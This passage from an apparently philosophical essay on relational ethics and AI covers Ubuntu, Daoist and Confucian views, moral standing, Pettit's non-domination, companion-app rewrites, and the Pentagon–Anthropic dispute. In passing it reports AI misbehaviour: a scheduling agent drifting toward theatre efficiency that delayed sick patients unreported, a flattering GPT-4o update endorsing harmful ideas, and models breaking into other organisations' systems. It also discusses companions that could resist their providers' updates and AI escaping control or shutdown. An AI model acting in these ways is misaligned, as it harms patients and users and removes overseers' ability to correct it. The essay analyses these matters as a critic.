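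Defenders of Ubuntu disagree about how to regard machines. Nancy Jecker and her co-authors argue that an African relational approach captures insights about the moral standing of social robots that many Western accounts miss. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* replies that a robot has no interests, so a tired colleague it covers for cannot return the favour. It adds that in sub-Saharan Africa, friendship with robots would not count towards anyone's personhood. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to relational personhood when people have many of their daily conversations with chatbots that simulate social life without sharing in it. If personhood depends on real relations between people, Ubuntu could be a reason to avoid close relationships with machines.

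### A Daoist gardener and Confucian roles

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic that took shape from the fourth century BC, contains a story about a labour-saving machine. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, sees an old gardener climb into a well, fill a pitcher and carry it out to water his plot. Zigong recommends a well sweep, a weighted pole that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener says he knows about the device and would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that people who use cunning machines do cunning work and end up with cunning hearts.

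Coeckelbergh worries that people who leave work to machines lose know-how. The gardener worries about what they come to care about, since someone who starts counting plots per day may find it hard to stop. A hospital that took the gardener's worry seriously would decide which work to keep free of such counting before it compared any products. But when Zigong reports the conversation, Confucius comments that the gardener looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside, and a family that depended on the garden might agree.

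Another chapter of the *Zhuangzi* attacks mastery directly. Bo Le, a famous horse trainer, brands, bridles and starves his horses into obedience until more than half are dead, and people still praise his skill. The story is a strong argument against controlling a creature that was living well without a trainer. It applies less easily to an AI model, which did not exist before its training.

Control and connection don't divide neatly into Western and Eastern attitudes. The Confucian tradition seems to give little support for closeness to machines. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes a Confucian ethics of living well in one's roles, as a parent, sibling, friend or subject. It suggests that a Confucian might be cautious about AI companions, which lack genuine feeling and could disturb family relations. In the third century BC, the Confucian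 philosopher Xunzi even urged people to stop admiring heaven and start managing what it provides, which sounds rather like Descartes. Japan has a tradition that is friendlier to machines, and people there have held funerals for robot companions.

### Different norms for different roles

Earp and colleagues avoid choosing one relation for all AI. Their model describes four functions that relationships between people can serve:

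- Care: meeting somebody's needs without expecting repayment.
- Transaction: exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- Hierarchy: coordinating people who have unequal authority.
- Mating: forming sexual and romantic bonds.

Each kind of relationship has norms that require some conduct and forbid other conduct. A parent has authority over a child but must also care for them, and so, unlike a shopkeeper, may not refuse them food because they cannot pay. Earp and colleagues ask how far these norms should carry over to AI in similar roles. When a user says they are lonely, changing the subject is a serious failure for a chatbot that screens for mental health problems but may be appropriate for one that tutors mathematics.

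On this approach, command suits some roles and not others. An AI assistant should take orders, but students may come to feel that they ought to obey a skilful AI teacher who tells them to hand in their homework. Earp and colleagues leave open whether a machine could have real authority or only behave as if it did. People also expect good subordinates to question orders that are unreasonable or wrong. The hospital's agent was a subordinate. A human scheduler who noticed that "theatre efficiency" had begun to delay sick patients would have told the manager, and a norm requiring the agent to do the same would have given the manager more control.

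The model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues are clear that it does not show those expectations are right. Roles are also hard to keep apart when one chatbot helps with both tax forms and heartbreak. The largest difficulty concerns care, because Earp and colleagues assume that present AI systems have no welfare, so a user can look after one without benefiting it. They also worry that people used to an endlessly patient companion will judge their friends more harshly.

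### Moral standing from relations

Most philosophers derive a being's moral standing from some property that it has, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. David Gunkel and Coeckelbergh derive it from how people live with a thing. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can look inside another being to check that it is conscious.
2. People do not usually wait for such a check. They give the dog a name and a place by the fire, and do neither for a pig that may be just as clever.
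3. So people grant standing through their relations with a being, and look for properties afterwards to justify it.
4. Standing therefore comes from those relations.

*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* distinguishes two versions of the relational view of moral standing. Gunkel argues that a robot's standing arises directly from how someone responds to it in an actual social encounter. Coeckelbergh argues that robots have standing indirectly, because people value them and people are valuable in themselves. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* calls relational ethics a promising alternative to deciding questions of standing by what a thing is.

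The step from the third claim to the fourth is weak. The example of the dog and the pig shows how people give consideration, but many would draw the opposite conclusion from it, that the pig deserves better.

#### A cruel community

Moral standing cannot come only from how a community lives with a being, so a defender of the relational account has to add something. The people of an isolated valley might make abandoned children herd their goats, and never name them, speak kindly to them or feel anything when one dies. Without an addition, the account implies that these children have no standing and that the villagers do them no wrong.

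The children had standing before any outsider heard of them, so counting outsiders, who would be horrified, does not explain that standing. Standing could instead depend on the relations the villagers *ought* to have with the children. This gives the right answer, but the obvious reason they ought to have those relations is that the children suffer and have lives of their own, which are properties of the children.

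Gunkel's best reply comes from Levinas, who held that the face of another person makes a demand whether or not anyone responds to it. On this view, the villagers' indifference is a failure to answer the children and does not settle their standing. This is a better theory, but it no longer makes standing depend on how people actually live with a being. It also needs a way to tell which things make demands. It is hard to explain why a goat herder's child does and the herder's stick does not without mentioning what a child is.

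Defenders of the kinship approach can fairly answer that communities have also cited properties to excuse cruelty. Lewis and colleagues recall that both scientists and preachers declared Indigenous people non-human. But they were wrong about those people, and their mistake is easier to explain if properties matter than if moral standing comes only from social practice.

Relations still matter, though more modestly, because they create additional duties, such as those parents have to their own children, and because people often discover what a being can feel by living closely with it. On this view, a neglected AI system in a warehouse could have standing if it can suffer, and people's love for a chatbot does not guarantee that it has any.

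#### Four tiers of relationship

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, turn the relational view into a framework for regulators. They do not claim that current AI is conscious. They sort systems by the relationship that the design encourages:

- Tier 0 is tool use, such as a search engine, and ordinary product safety is enough.
- Tier 1 covers systems that adapt to the user, such as recommendation programs, and requires developers to disclose this.
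- Tier 2 covers systems that remember, mirror emotions and so create attachment. Developers become accountable for the emotional effects and have to watch for dependence.
- Tier 3 covers systems designed as companions. Companies could not change a companion's personality without a plan to help users through it, and vulnerable users would get stronger protection.

Before releasing a conversational system, developers would also have to carry out a "relational impact assessment", similar to the environmental assessment before a construction project. This is a sensible proposal and would catch problems that an accuracy test misses. But almost every duty in it protects the user, so a regulator could adopt the whole list while believing that a chatbot has no moral standing.

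At Tier 3, Pasandi and Pasandi argue for treating the system itself with caution because wrongly denying standing to a conscious being might prolong real suffering. That brings back the hidden property their framework was meant to do without. If suffering is the reason for caution, the tiers measure the wrong thing, because a system with no companion features could suffer too. A company could also raise its product's tier by making it cling to people, which seems a poor reason to give it moral consideration.

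### Concern for robots and concern for people

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that the debate about robot rights distracts from harm to people. They see robots as things that people make and use as part of human life, and so not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They say ethicists should focus instead on the people AI already harms, including badly paid workers who label training data and people whom biased systems misjudge.

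Birhane and van Dijk's claim that concern for machines distracts from human welfare is partly empirical, and there is some historical evidence against it. William Wilberforce campaigned against the slave trade and also helped to found a society against cruelty to animals. Still, a panel that spends an afternoon discussing a chatbot's feelings has less time to discuss the workers who trained it. Kite's version of kinship avoids this problem better than most because it draws attention to the mines that supply the materials for computers. Birhane does not reject relational thinking, either. Her work on algorithms locates harm in relationships, and Pasandi and Pasandi cite it in support of their first principle. She and van Dijk take relations very seriously and conclude that the ones that matter are between people.

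Other critics worry that talk of connection encourages attachment to commercial products. Pasandi and Pasandi report that James Muldoon and Jul Jeonghyun Parke call AI companions "cruel companionship" because the companions promise intimacy but cannot return it. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite a study of 582 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika, in which Linnea Laestadius and colleagues found emotional dependence among users. Some users felt that Replika had needs they had to attend to.

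Ge and colleagues recommend experimenting with AI systems that have "needs", to make the relationship more mutual, because 59% of their Chinese respondents preferred an AI that also needs care. But if nothing in the system can benefit from that care, the user loses time and worries over a need that somebody designed. Such care can still help the person giving it, as when a child learns kindness from looking after a toy, but a lonely adult who cannot go to bed because the chatbot seems sad gains very little.

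Kinship in the traditions that Lewis and colleagues describe requires more of people than using an AI companion app does. The Lakota have a ceremony, the *huŋká*, for making someone a relative. According to the account that Kite quotes, a person who wants to hold one should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, and should give away all his possessions for the occasion. A company that sells an AI companion for a monthly fee asks the user to behave like a relative but takes on none of a relative's duties.

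## Who controls whom through the machine

The company behind an AI companion can change its character overnight, but its users can't. Saying that humans control the companion hides this difference, because "humans" includes both. Some philosophers think most talk of humans controlling AI has the same fault. In their view, the most important relation is between people, some of whom use the machine to control others. Coeckelbergh came close to this view when he found talk of masters and slaves useful for asking who gains power through automation and who loses a job.

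### Power behind the technology

Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that sensational stories about AI escaping human control get in the way of discussing how to govern it. They classify views of AI by two questions: whether people can control it, and whether it is value-free, meaning that it favours no particular goals or interests. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, had already used much the same questions to classify views of technology in general. On his scheme the four positions fall like this:

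| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| It is value-free | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| It is value-laden | Critical theory | Substantialism |

An instrumentalist would see the hospital's scheduling agent as a neutral device that serves whatever priorities the directors set. A determinist would expect hospitals to adopt such agents whatever anybody wants, because efficient technology spreads by its own logic. A substantialist would agree that nobody controls the technology, but would add that it changes how people see the world. Feenberg's main example is Heidegger, who thought that modern technology makes people see even patients as stock. A critical theorist would say that the agent favours certain interests because particular people made it that way, and that they could change it.

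Hipólito and Podosky defend critical theory. They think AI seems out of control because of the social and political power around it, not because it has become independent of human minds. They accept that AI may raise legitimate existential concerns, but trace these to organisations that control it and whose motives may conflict with the public interest.

This usefully corrects a hospital that tells a family "the algorithm moved your operation". But the table keeps some of the vagueness that Hipólito and Podosky object to, because it sorts cases by whether "people" can control AI. The vendor could change the hospital's agent in an evening and the patient couldn't change it at all, so which column applies depends on whose control is meant.

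The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff makes a more detailed case for analysing AI as a structure of power among people. He starts with the source of its abilities. In a 2020 article he described much of today's machine learning as "human-aided" because it depends on capturing the mental work of huge numbers of people. Someone who picks out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs to prove they are not a robot may also be labelling training data for a company. The hospital manager could be doing something similar, because the vendor can see from each veto which changes a human rejects and could use this to improve a product it sells to other hospitals.

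Mühlhoff also argues that if enough volunteers share their medical histories and shopping habits, a company can train a model to guess other people's illnesses from their shopping. By sharing their data, the volunteers give the company power over strangers who agreed to nothing. Mühlhoff therefore thinks that asking each person for consent can't solve the problem, which lies in how the arrangement connects many people's data to a few companies.

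A perfectly accurate and obedient model would leave this arrangement in place, and might even strengthen it. But power over strangers isn't always objectionable. A public health service has such power when it predicts who is at risk of a stroke and offers them a check-up. Mühlhoff's analysis needs a way to distinguish cases like this from objectionable ones.

### Freedom as non-domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. He later illustrated this with Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she likes, although he forbids macaroons. Pettit thinks she is not free, because whatever she does depends on Torvald's continuing good will, so he dominates her even when he forbids nothing. She would be almost entirely free if freedom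 meant only that nobody gets in the way.

Interfering with people doesn't always dominate them. A tax office takes money from people who would rather keep it, but in a well-run state the law limits what it can take, courts hear complaints, and voters can replace the government. Pettit's 1997 test for domination was whether something forces the powerful to track the interests and ideas of the people they interfere with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require an automated system to track relevant human reasons, but a system could do that because its owner is conscientious. Pettit's test would also require something that forces the owner to keep tracking people's interests and ideas even if the owner stops being conscientious.

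The philosopher Jonne Maas has applied this theory to machine learning. In Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, the examples of concentrated and uncontrolled power are platforms such as Google, Facebook and Uber. Maas's more general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People dominate others if they have superior power over them and don't have to account for how they use it.
2. Those affected by a machine-learning system depend on the people who develop and operate it to get things they need. This dependence gives developers and operators superior power.
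3. Because such systems are opaque and go on learning, nobody can at present properly hold developers and operators to account.
4. So developers and operators dominate the people whom their systems affect.

None of these steps requires a harmful output. A lender whose model has approved every applicant so far still dominates them if it can change the model tomorrow and refuse them all without having to explain the decision to anyone.

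Maas's claim about accountability gives too much weight to opacity, though. Even if nobody understood the models any better, a parliament could make vendors pay for any harm their updates cause. A landlord who scores tenants on an easily understood paper form may still dominate them if they have nowhere else to live and nobody to appeal to. Maas's remedies avoid this problem because they include outside audits and designs that let people contest a decision.

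Pettit's critics doubt that unused power matters so much. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of people could always gang up on anyone. This is a problem for the theory as an account of perfect freedom, but less of one for comparing two ways of running a hospital, since one may leave patients much more exposed to somebody's whim than the other.

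### The vendor and the patient

The gallbladder patient had none of Nyholm's five aspects of control over the scheduling agent, and would have had none even if the agent had worked perfectly. If the vendor's update had done no harm and the operation had gone ahead on time, the vendor could still have changed the patient's place in the queue on any night without telling anybody. Its contract with the hospital might forbid this, but the patient is not a party to the contract and probably couldn't enforce it.

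Pettit counts something as interference only if people do it more or less intentionally, so the drift towards full theatres, which nobody wanted, doesn't qualify. The vendor still dominates the patient, because it has the standing power to make such changes deliberately. The theory is also a poor guide to preventing accidents, because a vendor that answered to patients for everything it did could still release a faulty update.

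Someone who asks only how much control humans have might recommend giving the hospital a veto over updates. That would protect the hospital from the vendor, but the directors could then decide on their own to put full operating theatres ahead of sick patients, and patients would be no better able to object. Someone worried about domination would ask who has control and to whom they must answer. They might want every patient to have the right to appeal a postponement to a surgeon who can reverse it. They might also want a regulator that can inspect the agent's priorities and fine both the hospital and the vendor.

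Replacing the agent with people wouldn't necessarily help. A clerk in the old scheduling office could have moved a patient down the list because of a grudge, perhaps without anyone noticing. An agent that applied published priorities and kept a record outsiders could check would leave patients less at the mercy of any one person. Republican political theorists have long preferred the rule of law to the rule of individuals for much the same reason.

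### Companions that a company can rewrite

In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from Replika, its companion app. Users who had known their companions for months or years described them as "cold", "distant" or "a different person". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users found it much more flattering than the day before. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

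Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, uses such cases to argue that philosophers have misunderstood these relationships by treating them as having two parties. There are three positions, belonging to the user, the AI system and the company that provides it, but only two of them contain an agent, and the company acts from outside the conversation. Lange argues that the norms of friendship and other personal relationships presuppose three conditions:

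- Independence: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- Non-control: no outsider can decide alone how either party responds.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace, remake or remove either party while the relationship formally continues.

A person can be influenced by others and still be independent. A friend's upbringing shapes her sense of humour, but that humour is still hers and can survive pressure from other people. By contrast, an AI companion's warmth lasts only as long as its provider wants it to. The provider decides the system's dispositions, can change them without its consent or resistance, and can end its existence as a continuing character. Lange calls this combination "constitutive control". A provider can have this control without predicting any of the companion's sentences, because the provider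 sets the limits within which the companion's replies vary.

Earp and colleagues compared relationships with AI to a child's relationship with a nanny, in which parents set the terms. If the comparison holds, the provider's power may not be unusual. Lange replies that parents control the nanny's role but not her character. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire somebody else, and the child knows that the nanny is new. But when a company replaces the model behind a companion, the new model takes over the old one's name and memories.

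Lange thinks it is *pro tanto* wrong (wrong unless stronger reasons outweigh it) to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, which prevents anyone from honouring them. The power isn't wrong by itself, since a novelist has it over a character whom readers love. Lange compares the provider to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deepest trust but can reassign any adviser or rewrite the script whenever it likes. Even if the firm gives notice and pays compensation, it has invited people to rely on something it was never in a position to promise.

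As a result, a companion can express care without anyone in the conversation being committed to the user. She confides in the companion, but the company decides what happens to what she says, and she can't confront the company in the conversation. If an update feels like a betrayal, nobody in the conversation can apologise for it. Telling her how the product works wouldn't solve this. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Lange points out that even if Roxane had known this, she could not have held Christian answerable for words that were not his.

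Lange distinguishes this wrong from domination. A provider that had the same power over a tool but encouraged no attachment could dominate its users without committing this wrong. A company could therefore meet Lange's objection by making its chatbot colder, but Pettit would still ask who could stop the company from changing it.

The power to rewrite a companion can also protect people. OpenAI used it to withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT, which had endorsed harmful ideas. Lange proposes limiting this power rather than abolishing it. Under the proposal, companies should not build a companion that says "I'll always be here for you" unless they will keep that promise. They should also give notice of updates that change established companions, submit those updates to independent review, and help users move if the service ends. These rules seem sensible, but a company that discovers its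 companion encouraging self-harm can't wait for a notice period. The rules would need an exception for emergencies, with a review afterwards to check that the emergency was real.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American armed forces, a much more powerful customer, have made a similar complaint about Anthropic. They had been using its Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

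In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the new term. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution, and ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, relying on two laws.

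The department's case was about control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an under secretary cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him wonder whether the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and objects to the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

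Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also said the government was punishing it for its views. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California largely agreed and found that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation. She noted that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the department is running it, and cannot directly see how the department uses it or enforce its terms by technical means.

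On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying the other law, ruled for the department by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's criticism of the ruling, quotes the majority as saying that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority answered the point about the back door by observing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. It also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting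 of Anthropic* (2026).

The two courts disagree less about control than their rulings suggest. Of the aspects of control that Nyholm describes, Anthropic lacked monitoring and intervention once the department was running a model, but it could still change later versions. Judge Lin wrote mostly about the model in use, while the appeals court gave more weight to later versions.

The majority's reasoning is close to Pettit's, since a supplier's good intentions don't remove its power. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied similar reasoning to the government's power over suppliers. She argued that Congress had meant the law to address deliberate subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The government and the supplier could therefore each complain of being at the other's mercy.

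The department has the better claim on military decisions, because an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners and customers. But this supports buying from another company, which Judge Lin said the department was free to do, more clearly than it supports the label. The majority replied that contractors also build Claude into what they sell, so checking every use would be slow and uncertain. That is a fair practical point, but replacing Claude wouldn't remove the power that worried the department, because any new supplier would also train its own models. Even with a supplier that had agreed to its terms, the department would depend on that supplier's next update.

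The people the department might watch had no part in the negotiations. Anthropic's terms gave them some extra protection for as long as Anthropic chose to insist on it, much as Nora has her freedom for as long as Torvald allows it. Without those terms, they rely on surveillance law that may be out of date. Someone concerned about their domination would want a law that bound both the department and its suppliers, and that the people affected could enforce in court.

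On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the label under one law stands, and Judge Lin's ruling against the label under the other remains in effect.

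### Systems that nobody controls

Luka could rewrite Replika, and Anthropic can train the next Claude. People who fear losing control of AI are thinking of systems that nobody could rewrite or switch off. Asking who controls whom through such a machine seems to miss their concern. Wiener's reason for keeping the power to stop a machine would apply no matter how fairly people shared that power.

Lange limits the argument about companions to systems that cannot resist their providers. A companion that could refuse its company's updates would be more independent and harder for an outsider to remake, so it would do better on all three of Lange's conditions, but it would also be much closer to what safety researchers fear.

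In the incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, its models broke into other organisations' systems without anyone having wanted them to. Hipólito and Podosky might reply that AI remains subject to control, so worrying about control of the models themselves is a distraction, but a hidden human motive doesn't explain these incidents. The appeals judges raised a similar worry about Claude at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The model would have been no more predictable if Anthropic had accepted all of the department's terms.

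Pettit's theory could perhaps cover a system that escaped human control. If the system pursued its own goals and could interfere with people as it liked, they would be subject to its power much as Nora is subject to Torvald's. But elections, courts and audits, the usual remedies for domination, work on people and organisations that have something to lose, and a fine would not deter a program that nobody could switch off.

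The question of who answers to whom is more useful before anyone loses control of a system, when somebody is deciding whether to build it and connect it to the world. Most of the people a mistake would harm have no say in that decision. A developer might test for longer if it had to justify the risk to them instead of justifying the delay to investors.

The two concerns can also call for opposite measures. Lange notes that no outsider could rewrite a companion that ran on the user's own computer under the user's control. A hospital that ran its own copy of the scheduling model would likewise be safe from overnight updates. But if the vendor later discovered a dangerous fault, it could only send a warning and hope that every hospital read it. A switch that let the vendor stop every copy at once would protect patients from the fault, but it would also let the vendor halt surgery in all those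 hospitals. One compromise would keep the switch but require the vendor to justify each use to a regulator within a day, and let the regulator turn the copies back on.
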